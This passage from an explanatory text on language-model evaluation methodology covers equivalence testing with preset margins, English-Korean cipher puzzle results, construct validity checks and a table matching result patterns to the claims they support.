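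*NOLLI* tests for equivalence properly, with a margin of 10 points set in advance. On puzzles translated directly between English and Korean, the gaps for 12 models ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and all passed the test. On the puzzles that could be paired, McNemar's test found differences for four models before any correction for multiple testing. These results are compatible because a difference can be real and still be smaller than the margin. Ten of the 12 models did slightly better in English, so English may well have a small advantage. The results support equivalence within 10 points, but not the claim that the models are equally good in both languages.

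The margin should depend on how large a difference would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, its threshold for a meaningful effect, and reports that its result was still compatible with an effect of that size. Very large studies have the opposite problem, because almost any trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with more than 11,000 paired trials, gives the smallest margin its data support. In the example with 20 losses and 20 gains, the smallest supported margin would be about 5.2 points.

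### Whether the test measures what it claims to

A precisely measured difference is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

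About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, which can be a challenge in itself. The researchers advise testing such side skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake does not count as a failure of reasoning. They also recommend analysing wrong answers, since errors unrelated to the intended ability are a sign of a poor test.

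*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks. Tests of the same ability should give related scores (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (*discriminant validity*). If a disguised planning test measures planning, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other planning tests than with scores on tests of copying odd strings.

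The Korean ciphers show how such a check can mislead. Across 12 models, cipher accuracy correlated at 0.93 to 0.95 with accuracy on the exercises that involved syllable blocks, but at only 0.39 with accuracy on shifting separate letters. This gap is weak evidence that the ciphers depend on handling blocks, because 11 of the 12 models scored at least 95% at shifting letters, which left little variation to correlate with cipher accuracy. The drop from 97.9% to below 30% when blocks were involved is much better evidence.

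*Best Practice* (2026) recommends scoring all models by the same criteria but not always giving them the same prompt. It is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Using an identical prompt is suitable for testing that prompt's effect, but a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about what that model can do. The interpretation of results is outside the document's scope.

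### What each result permits a tester to write

Any of these statements should name the model, its reasoning setting and the limits on its answers.

| Pattern of results | Wording that it permits |
|---|---|
| The score falls, and the model fails the comprehension check | "The model did not follow the new rules in this prompt." |
| The score falls with one set of names | "The score fell with these names." |
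| The score falls on average over many randomly drawn sets | "Renaming of this kind lowers the model's score." |
| The drop is also clearly larger than people's on the same items | "Renaming hurts this model more than it hurts these people." The scale should be stated. |
| The drop disappears with more reasoning, another format or tools | "The model can do the task with this help." The lower score describes the restricted setting. |
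| The drop is not significant, and the interval is wide | "The test could not tell whether the form matters." |
| The 90% interval lies inside a margin chosen in advance | "The form changes the score by less than this margin." |
| Both scores are close to zero or to guessing | "The test was too hard to measure the effect of the form." |
| Both scores are high on new problems with several sets of names | "The model solves problems of this kind without the usual names." |
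| The failure persists across reasonable encodings, instructions, formats and budgets, although the items are known to be solvable | "The results are evidence of a capability limit in this model, within the resources tested." |
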